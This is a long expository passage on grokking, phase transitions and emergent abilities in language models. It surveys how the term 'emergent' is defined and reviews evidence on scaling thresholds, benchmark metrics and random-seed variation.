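Researchers often call grokking and similar jumps phase transitions, a term from physics. When water boils, a small change in temperature takes a very large system from one state to another. The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, one state is more stable below a critical value of a parameter such as temperature, and another is more stable above it. The system can also show hysteresis, meaning that the jump happens at a different value when the parameter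 is rising than when it is falling.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) used "phase transition" in this technical sense in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They derived a description of simplified two-layer networks in which two minima compete, one for memorising the data and one for the general rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how these minima exchange stability, and notes that simulations accompanying the derivation show hysteresis and mixed phases. The phase transition here is a mathematical result about a defined model, although the calculation relies on approximations.

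The same 2025 paper argues that the framework extends naturally to small language models. This extension remains an analogy until someone derives the competing minima for such a model or finds the hysteresis they would cause. A steep learning curve is not enough to establish it, because the two-weight network also produces one. That network's solution is smooth throughout and no parameter crosses a critical value, so the steep part is just exponential growth becoming large enough to see.

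Much of the language about phase transitions in trained language models is descriptive in this way. The change that Song and colleagues saw in Pythia between steps 256 and 512 is one example. Induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, also form within a short window of training. These changes may be transitions in the strict sense, but to establish that, a researcher would have to vary a parameter and the size of the system, rather than plot one run against time, and check whether the jump sharpens at a fixed critical value.

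### Studying the history of a network

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers should treat a model as a snapshot of its training process. Most research examines why a finished model gave a certain output, and they want more research on why the model developed that behaviour during training. They propose to judge progress by three increasingly difficult tasks: predicting a property before training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property.

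For example, experiments found that neurons that respond to a single class of image harm a network's performance, although they had seemed like natural units for explaining it. Researchers who studied earlier stages of training found that these neurons were left over from the beginning of the run. In another example, researchers changed when a language model developed internal representations of syntax, and found that these representations caused a later improvement in grammar. They could not have established that order of events by analyzing only the finished model.

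In the paper, Biderman and colleagues also answer several objections. They accept that engineers have improved models for years without a theory of training, and that developers need fixes for harmful behaviour now. But they reply that such fixes often fail in new situations, and that they want to add to existing work, not replace it. Some people think networks are too complicated for theory, and in response they cite scaling laws, which predict loss well despite the randomness of training.

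Grokking supports their case, since two checkpoints with almost the same training and test loss could differ greatly in how much of the general method they contained. But the finished network matters too, because Nanda and colleagues had to work out its algorithm before they knew what to look for in the earlier checkpoints.

Biderman and colleagues report that a partly trained copy of a large model is a better predictor of which text the model will memorise than a smaller, fully trained model. But its predictions are still not accurate enough to identify the particular passages in advance, even when researchers know the full data set and the order in which it will be used in training.

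## What counts as an emergent ability, and which ones have been reported

Sudden improvement can happen within one training run, but researchers have also looked for it by comparing finished language models of different sizes. Their standard example is three-digit addition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The models had no special training in addition and worked from a few solved examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Loss on ordinary text falls smoothly over such a range of model sizes.

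Many researchers call this ability emergent, but the word has at least four meanings in the literature. An ability can be emergent in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of the word

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For few-shot tasks, they count an ability as present once performance rises well above random guessing. They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that entirely new properties appear in large and complex systems.

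"Emergent" can also mean that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues present this as a consequence of their definition, but it does not follow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Professional basketball players, for example, have abilities that they lacked at the age of five, but they acquired them gradually.

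Whether an ability is predictable depends on what the forecaster knows and measures. The single neuron can store a bit only when w is above 1, and we can calculate that threshold from the slope of tanh. But someone who had only tested the neuron's memory at values of w below 1 would have seen it fail every time.

Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that use the word this way for numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. It is hard to decide what counts as explicit training. Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so on a strict reading every other ability is emergent. But predicting the token after "12 + 30 =" is practice at adding, and any very large collection of text contains sums.

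Krakauer and colleagues prefer a definition of emergence from complexity science. A system has emergent properties if a new, simpler description of the whole can predict its behaviour without the details of its parts. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe using quantities such as pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. Under this definition, an emergent property doesn't have to appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

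Three cases show how the meanings differ. The first is GPT-3's addition. The second is answering trivia questions, where the largest GPT-3 model set a record, although Wei and colleagues say the improvement with scale was smooth and predictable. The third is a hypothetical world, which Havlík (2025) imagines in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, where people had only ever used large models.

| Case | Small models lack it, large ones have it | Unpredictable from smaller models | Not explicitly trained for | A simpler description of the whole works |
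|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes | Yes, if accuracy is the only evidence | Yes, unless sums in the training text count | Not shown |
| Trivia questions | Not in Wei and colleagues' usage, because the rise is smooth | No | Yes, unless facts in the training text count | Not shown |
| Addition where only large models exist | Nothing to compare with | Nothing to extrapolate from | Same as in our world | Same as in our world |

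The large model in Havlík's imagined world could have exactly the same weights as one in ours. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, its ability to add would count as emergent in our world but not in his, so the definition can't describe the network alone. They could reply that in both worlds a smaller model would fail at addition if someone trained one. That would preserve the comparison between sizes, but unpredictability would still depend on the evidence that people happen to have.

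### Looking for a simpler description inside the network

The complexity-science meaning of emergence is hard to apply to language models. In a gas or a crystal, complex behaviour arises from huge numbers of nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit a vast amount of human writing, and much of the structure in the model's behaviour comes from that writing.

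A model's answers therefore do not show whether it has a compact internal description of a task or a huge number of separate rules learned from the data. A jump in accuracy does not show this either, because a computer program that works only once its last part is in place also improves suddenly, and Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence.

They propose to look inside the network for five signs, at least some of which should be present:

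- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at some value of a control variable, as in a phase transition.
- **Compression:** the network forms a compressed version of its data and uses it.
- **New building blocks:** the network finds a small "alphabet" of elements that can encode the regularities in the data.
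- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal vectors represented the state of the board, which nobody had shown it. This may be emergence through compression, and the finding did not involve comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues remain unconvinced, partly because a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which is less compact than a board. They also think there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the model's predictions.

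The small network that learned to add modulo 113 seems to be a stronger case. Nanda and colleagues described its method with five circles, and removing nearly everything else from its output made it more accurate. It therefore fits the complexity-science meaning quite well, but it fails the test of not being explicitly trained, because they trained it only to do addition.

Krakauer and colleagues might not accept this example, because they also write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. But their list of knowledge-in emergence includes filters in the visual system that evolution or learning produced. If learned structure can count as emergent in the visual system, explicit training alone should not rule it out in a network.

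Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard. They ask whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from the circuit without knowing the other details of the weights. Researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but not yet for most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues list.

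Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they define by how few ideas and how little effort a solver needs. A physicist can reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound, whereas a pocket calculator performs many operations well but cannot adapt one of them to a new purpose. They argue that language models show emergent abilities at best. High scores on difficult problems would not refute this, because scores don't measure how economically a model solves them.

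### Havlík's argument from complexity

Havlík thinks that definitions based on scale or surprise describe symptoms. In his view, the abilities of neural networks are emergent because of the kind of system that a network is, and they are as genuinely emergent as the properties that physicists, chemists and biologists study. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Each neuron only adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function. An ability such as recognising cats is spread over many weights, so it belongs to the whole network and to no single neuron.
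2. The neurons' functions are nonlinear. If they were linear, all the layers would collapse into one and the network could not learn complex patterns.
3. Networks are extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again.
4. There is therefore no analytical way to derive a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons. The only way to find out what it will be able to do is to train it.
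5. Other sciences call such properties of a whole emergent, so the abilities of neural networks are emergent too.

The weak point is the move to step 4. Consider the rule

x(t+1) = 4 x(t) (1 − x(t))

for x between 0 and 1. It is nonlinear and chaotic. Small differences double at each step on average, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 0.1 in 30 steps. Yet there is an exact formula for the state at any time, x(t) = sin²(2ᵗ a), where a is an angle with sin² a = x(0). Anyone who knows the starting value precisely enough can calculate the thousandth state without calculating the 999 before it. Nonlinearity and sensitivity together do not imply that simulation is the only route.

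McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, distinguishes the limits that sensitivity to starting conditions places on forecasts of a chaotic system from the question of whether a scientist can deduce a property of the whole from the parts and their interactions. McKenzie defines emergence as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and cites the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who examined four systems with novel and robust properties and showed rigorously that in all four the theory of the whole could be reduced to a more basic theory. Step 1 of Havlík's argument establishes novelty, which is compatible with reduction.

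Neural networks also provide counterexamples. Saxe and colleagues derived the learning times of deep linear networks from an equation for their weights, although those weights change nonlinearly during training. Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm from a trained network's internals. Sensitivity also affects some properties much more than others. The PolyPythias runs differed on many individual answers, but their average accuracy was usually similar.

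For large language models, step 4 is still a fair description of current practice. Havlík supports it with an idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulating the system. A strongly emergent property would be irreducible even in principle. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who write about emergence almost always mean the weak kind, which is grounded in a system's parts and their interactions. Havlík writes only that deriving a model's abilities in advance is very difficult and "probably impossible", so his argument supports weak emergence at most.

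CSET accepts a similar conclusion and says that every ability of a trained network is emergent in the broad sense. Used this way, the word no longer distinguishes three-digit addition from the things that small models can do, so we have to look at the measurements to learn which abilities need a larger model.

### The record in 2022

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of language models. For each ability, they recorded the smallest model that had it and the computation used to train that model. Some of their entries are:

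| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
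| Mathematical word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Following instructions for new tasks, after training on instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These entries mark the scale at which an ability became detectable, when a model may still be far from competent. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model got only 8% of three-digit additions right. The threshold varied between model families. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 models first scored above baseline at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models needed 68 billion and about five times as much computation.

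Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. On word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in the largest LaMDA models, at around 10²³ training operations. Wei and colleagues describe this scale as roughly 100 billion parameters, although they list 68 billion. Similarly, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at around 100 billion parameters.

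The last row of the table shows that an ability missing at one scale may still appear at a larger one. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging a word's meaning in context, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they suggested a model that could read text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded without such a change.

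On some measures, larger models did worse. In one test, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, although the largest Gopher model later beat chance by more than 20 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of the test. Larger models could also produce more toxic continuations and were more likely to memorise their training text. On a test of social bias, larger models could show more bias when the question was ambiguous.

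Parameters were not the only thing that grew. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on about 300 billion tokens, which for 13 billion parameters gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

This number is the one in the table. In the GPT-3 family, computation rises in exact proportion to the number of parameters, so comparing the models cannot separate the effects of the two.

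Results from two other model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, also leave open whether emergence depends on the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and more text. Both models did far better than chance on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. Models from the same families with around 10 billion parameters or fewer, trained with about 10²² operations or fewer, did no better than guessing. The successful models had more of both, so a threshold in either would fit the results.

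### Smaller models that pass the old thresholds

In 2022, Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability requires a fixed scale, because they already knew of exceptions. They found 14 tasks on which PaLM, with 62 billion parameters and less training computation, beat chance while LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better data and a different way of splitting numbers into digits may have helped PaLM. Other researchers had also trained an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture to follow instructions.

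The gap has since become much larger. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as the LaMDA model in the table, on 18 school mathematics problems. At its best temperature, it solved 11 of them by writing out its reasoning. This shows that a model can reason usefully in writing with far fewer than 68 billion parameters, but the problems were few and different from those given to LaMDA, so the result does not measure how far the threshold has moved.

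Addition gives the most extreme comparison. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random tests. The network must use attention and write its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding program may not do the arithmetic. The contest began with two trained networks, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and made no errors. Contestants who set the weights by hand needed only 10 parameters. An AI agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) later designed a network with 5, which got all 10,010 test additions right.

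Several contestants had earlier seen accuracy on addition change sharply at around 800 parameters. Better designs and training methods later produced accurate networks less than a tenth of that size, so the sharp change came from the methods of the time rather than from addition itself.

These networks can only add, and their designers built knowledge of the task into them. The five-parameter network, for example, uses a position code that repeats every 11 positions, which is the distance between matching digits if a single symbol separates two ten-digit numbers. The code is fixed, so the contest does not count it as a parameter. GPT-3, by contrast, had to identify the task as addition from a few examples, using the same weights it used for every other task. The contest therefore shows that addition needs very few parameters, but not that a general language model could learn it with so few.

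In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used five common benchmarks to study how much performance developers of general models could get from a given number of parameters. Among openly available models released since 2023, the best performance relative to size doubled about every 3.3 months, so a model half as large could match the best performance from 3.3 months earlier. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 12 in a year. They note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

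### Abilities that still depend on size

Knowledge of obscure facts has not followed this trend. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed those that a model could answer by reasoning. Some ask when a particular institution was founded, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

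Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li estimated the improvement at 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend that Xiao and colleagues found would have implied 1.29 points.

The likely reason is storage. If all we know is that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, specifying the year takes about 9 bits, which reasoning can't supply. In earlier experiments, transformers could store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the founding years of a million institutions would take at least 4.5 million parameters. A procedure such as addition has a short description that works for all numbers, so better training can fit it into a much smaller network.

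The data mixture affects even the size at which a model learns facts. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed made-up biographies into a large collection of web text. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing from the biographies. The share of biographies in the mixture also had a threshold, below which a model could train on each fact thousands of times without memorising it. The biographies and the web text compete for a model's limited capacity.

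Other recent studies link abilities to size without finding a sharp threshold. Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey, analysed public scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sudden transition. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks, including advanced mathematics. Their analysis covers many more models than the 2022 record did, but those models also differ in data and training, and the averages could hide jumps within a single model family.

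Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled those differences by training 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition tasks. Near the size where the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A threshold based on one model of each size can therefore depend partly on the random seed. A separate dispute is whether the sudden gains in the 2022 record come from the choice of metric.

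### Why a higher benchmark score does not isolate scale

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Such a large gain in 14 months looks like a very strong case of emergence with scale.

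But nobody outside the companies can plot these scores against exact parameter counts. Li notes that developers of closed models do not disclose parameter counts, and estimates based on the factual questions could be about three times too high or too low. Three things besides parameters and training text also changed in this period.

One is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt problems after pretraining and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Berti and colleagues treat models trained this way, often called reasoning models, as a separate class from ordinary language models. Reinforcement learning changes the training objective as well as the amount of training, so a scaling law fitted to next-token prediction does not cover it.

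When a model can use tools, a benchmark measures the model and its tools together. A model that can run programs does not need to do long calculations in its own layers, and one that can search the web does not need to store every fact.

The third is computation at the time of use. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose among them. Suppose that it has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can recognise a correct solution. Its chance of success after k attempts is

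1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. The same weights could therefore produce a very low score or a very high one, depending on the number of attempts. Real gains from repeated attempts are usually smaller, because a model may have no chance on some problems and may not recognise a correct proof. The calculation shows only that a large rise in a score does not by itself imply a larger network.

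To measure the effect of scale, a developer would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, with and without reinforcement learning, and test them all with the same tools and the same limit on computation. Even then, the developer might not be able to say how much of the gain came from scale. Suppose a small model solves 5% of the problems with or without reinforcement learning, while a large one solves 10% without it and 90% with it. Increasing the size adds 5 percentage points without reinforcement learning and 85 with it. The 2022 results for chain-of-thought prompting showed a similar pattern, since the prompting helped only the larger models.

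## Whether sudden gains come from the way ability is measured

Many tests give a language model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a near miss. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. If they are right, some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues recorded result from the way the tests are scored rather than from sudden changes in the models.

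### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument has four steps:

1. A model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one.
2. The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. The test counts an answer as correct only if all of its L tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, this happens with probability p^L.
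4. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero over most of the range of p and then rises steeply. A plot of the score against model size can therefore look flat and then jump, although nothing in the models changed suddenly.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Probability that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
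| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising the per-token probability from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the exact score, while the smaller rise from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token gain. Token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, behaves roughly like the number of wrong tokens.

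Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of cutoff. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 in the correct option's probability moves the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), and the same rise lowers it only from 0.52 to 0.48. But the score on a benchmark of many questions will jump only if many of them cross the cutoff at about the same model size.

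Step 3 is an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent. For example, forgetting a carry can make two digits wrong at once. Step 1 matters more, because a smooth average loss can hide a sudden fall on the few tokens that make up one task. Researchers have to measure the loss on those tokens to know whether it falls smoothly.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

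Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy rose sharply with size, but the improvement looked smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by token edit distance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, however, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens between them.

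They then examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of sudden gains. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of cases. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If 90% of the tasks used those two metrics, they would account for about 90% of the sudden gains even if the choice of metric had no effect.

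A more direct test used the published outputs of Google's LaMDA models. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and computed the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn about chance findings, since BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some will look emergent by accident. (They put the total at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to about 90,000.)

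Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several characters correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that this happened in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming that emergent abilities are impossible.

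### Successes too rare to count

A test can also miss progress because it is too short. With 100 items, accuracy moves in steps of 1%. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will get every item wrong in about nine out of ten such tests, so it usually scores the same as a model with no ability. Its success rate could rise a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, while its measured accuracy stayed at zero. A researcher needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success at a rate of 0.1%.

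Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems for this reason and found that all four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the same items but had models attempt each one more times. They agree about resolution but object to changing the metric, because a smooth substitute does not explain why the exact score, which is what people care about, rises suddenly.

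In the PassUntil method, a program samples answers to an item until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. The researchers set r as low as 1 or 2 and stop at a limit such as 100,000 samples. With r = 1, the estimate is too high for rare successes (a true rate of 0.001 gives an average estimate of about 0.007), but the method can still detect success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

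Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. The small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On three tasks, the rates closely followed

success rate = exp(−c N^(−α))

where c and α are now positive constants fitted to the results. This is the same form that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. After fitting it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted that the largest model in the first series would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems per attempt. The measured rate was 5.990%. A match that close was probably lucky, because the same method missed by about 3% on the same problems in the second series and by 19% on a task of guessing films from emoji.

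Some curves departed from the formula even at better resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose smoothly but accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows the formula, needing several correct steps makes the curve rise more slowly, because the hardest step increasingly limits the result. Combining such steps therefore cannot explain the acceleration. The evidence for acceleration is limited, however, because each task had only 20 questions.

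Repeated sampling works only where a random guess almost never succeeds. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives an average score of 25%. At two standard errors, distinguishing a true accuracy of 25.1% from guessing would take about 750,000 questions, and the MMLU exams have about 14,000.

### Disagreements over the original curves

Berti and colleagues object to several of the plots in the 2023 paper. Some of the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues call smooth are visibly irregular, and Schaeffer and colleagues offer no statistical test of how well their formula fits. The plots with the extra arithmetic problems also have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. For the longer answers, accuracy still went from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models. The logarithmic axis is right for showing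 that small models' accuracy is above zero, but most of the practical gain came between those last two models.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to measuring usefulness by edit distance. It matters less if the question is whether the model's outputs changed gradually, since a model that gets three digits right has learned something that exact match doesn't measure.

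Berti and colleagues object to the cutoff that the BIG-bench analysis used for calling a result emergent. The emergence score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). They say the cutoff was 100 and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. Their example is four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which produce an emergence score of 8.5. The rise to 90% looks like a jump, but 8.5 is also below their suggested cutoff of 20, so the problem may be the formula when there are only a few model sizes.

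Performance on a few tasks jumps even when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list naming chemical elements, writing words in phonetic symbols and translating between French and English. The translation result is a weak counterexample, because one report of it used BLEU, a metric that compares short sequences of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is discontinuous, since a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. The experiments by Gu and colleagues with made-up biographies are better evidence, because their thresholds in model size and data mixture also appeared in the validation loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

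### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis, rather than changing the measure of ability on the vertical axis. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of the same data. On each of 12 tests in English and Chinese, the scores of large and small models fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against loss.

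On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and a set of school mathematics problems in both English and Chinese. A threshold in loss need not correspond to a fixed model size, since a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. This may partly explain why newer small models succeed at sizes below the old thresholds.

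To check whether the scoring method caused the threshold, Du and colleagues used two continuous measures on the two sets of exams, the predicted probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The probability also stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect any ability to answer the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the four options are correct equally often, while one that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model does better than guessing, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is not progress on the task. The score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

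Du and colleagues reject another continuous measure, the perplexity of the correct option, which other researchers had used to show smooth improvement. This perplexity falls whenever the model gives the correct option a higher probability, even if the wrong options become more probable too. Suppose a model first gives each of four options a probability of 0.01, with the rest going to other text, and later gives each of them 0.20. The correct option has become 20 times more probable, but it is still no more probable than the others. A measure for multiple-choice tests has to compare the options, or at least have a clear baseline for guessing.

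Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which has the same first author as the 2023 paper. They measured how closely a model's result on each question followed its training computation. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer among all possible text. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and switching to the Brier score did not restore it, which shows that a smooth metric is not necessarily predictable.

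The results of Du and colleagues are strong evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the gains on the two sets of exams. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, which the researchers scored only by exact match, so rare successes could have gone unnoticed. The curves also bend at the threshold and then rise gradually rather than jump. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens.

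### Hundreds of training runs at each size

These studies mostly used one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to apply the method to 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards, with hints marking which digits belonged together. Zhao and colleagues tested each network on 64,000 problems, enough to detect even low success rates.

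At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers.

A simplified example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises evenly from 14% to 86%. Someone who trains one network of each size will see a single jump from 5% to 95% about 57% of the time, and it can come at any of the four steps between sizes. In most other cases, they will see a curve that goes up and down. Using the same seed for every size does not prevent this, because the starting weights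 it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a larger one.

To rule out scoring as the cause, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these values over the test. This measure is continuous, and one serious error raises it even when the other tokens are easy. The results still formed two clusters.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They report 80 such runs for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's results. The outcomes on MMLU were:

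| Model | Share of exam questions in the training data | Accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

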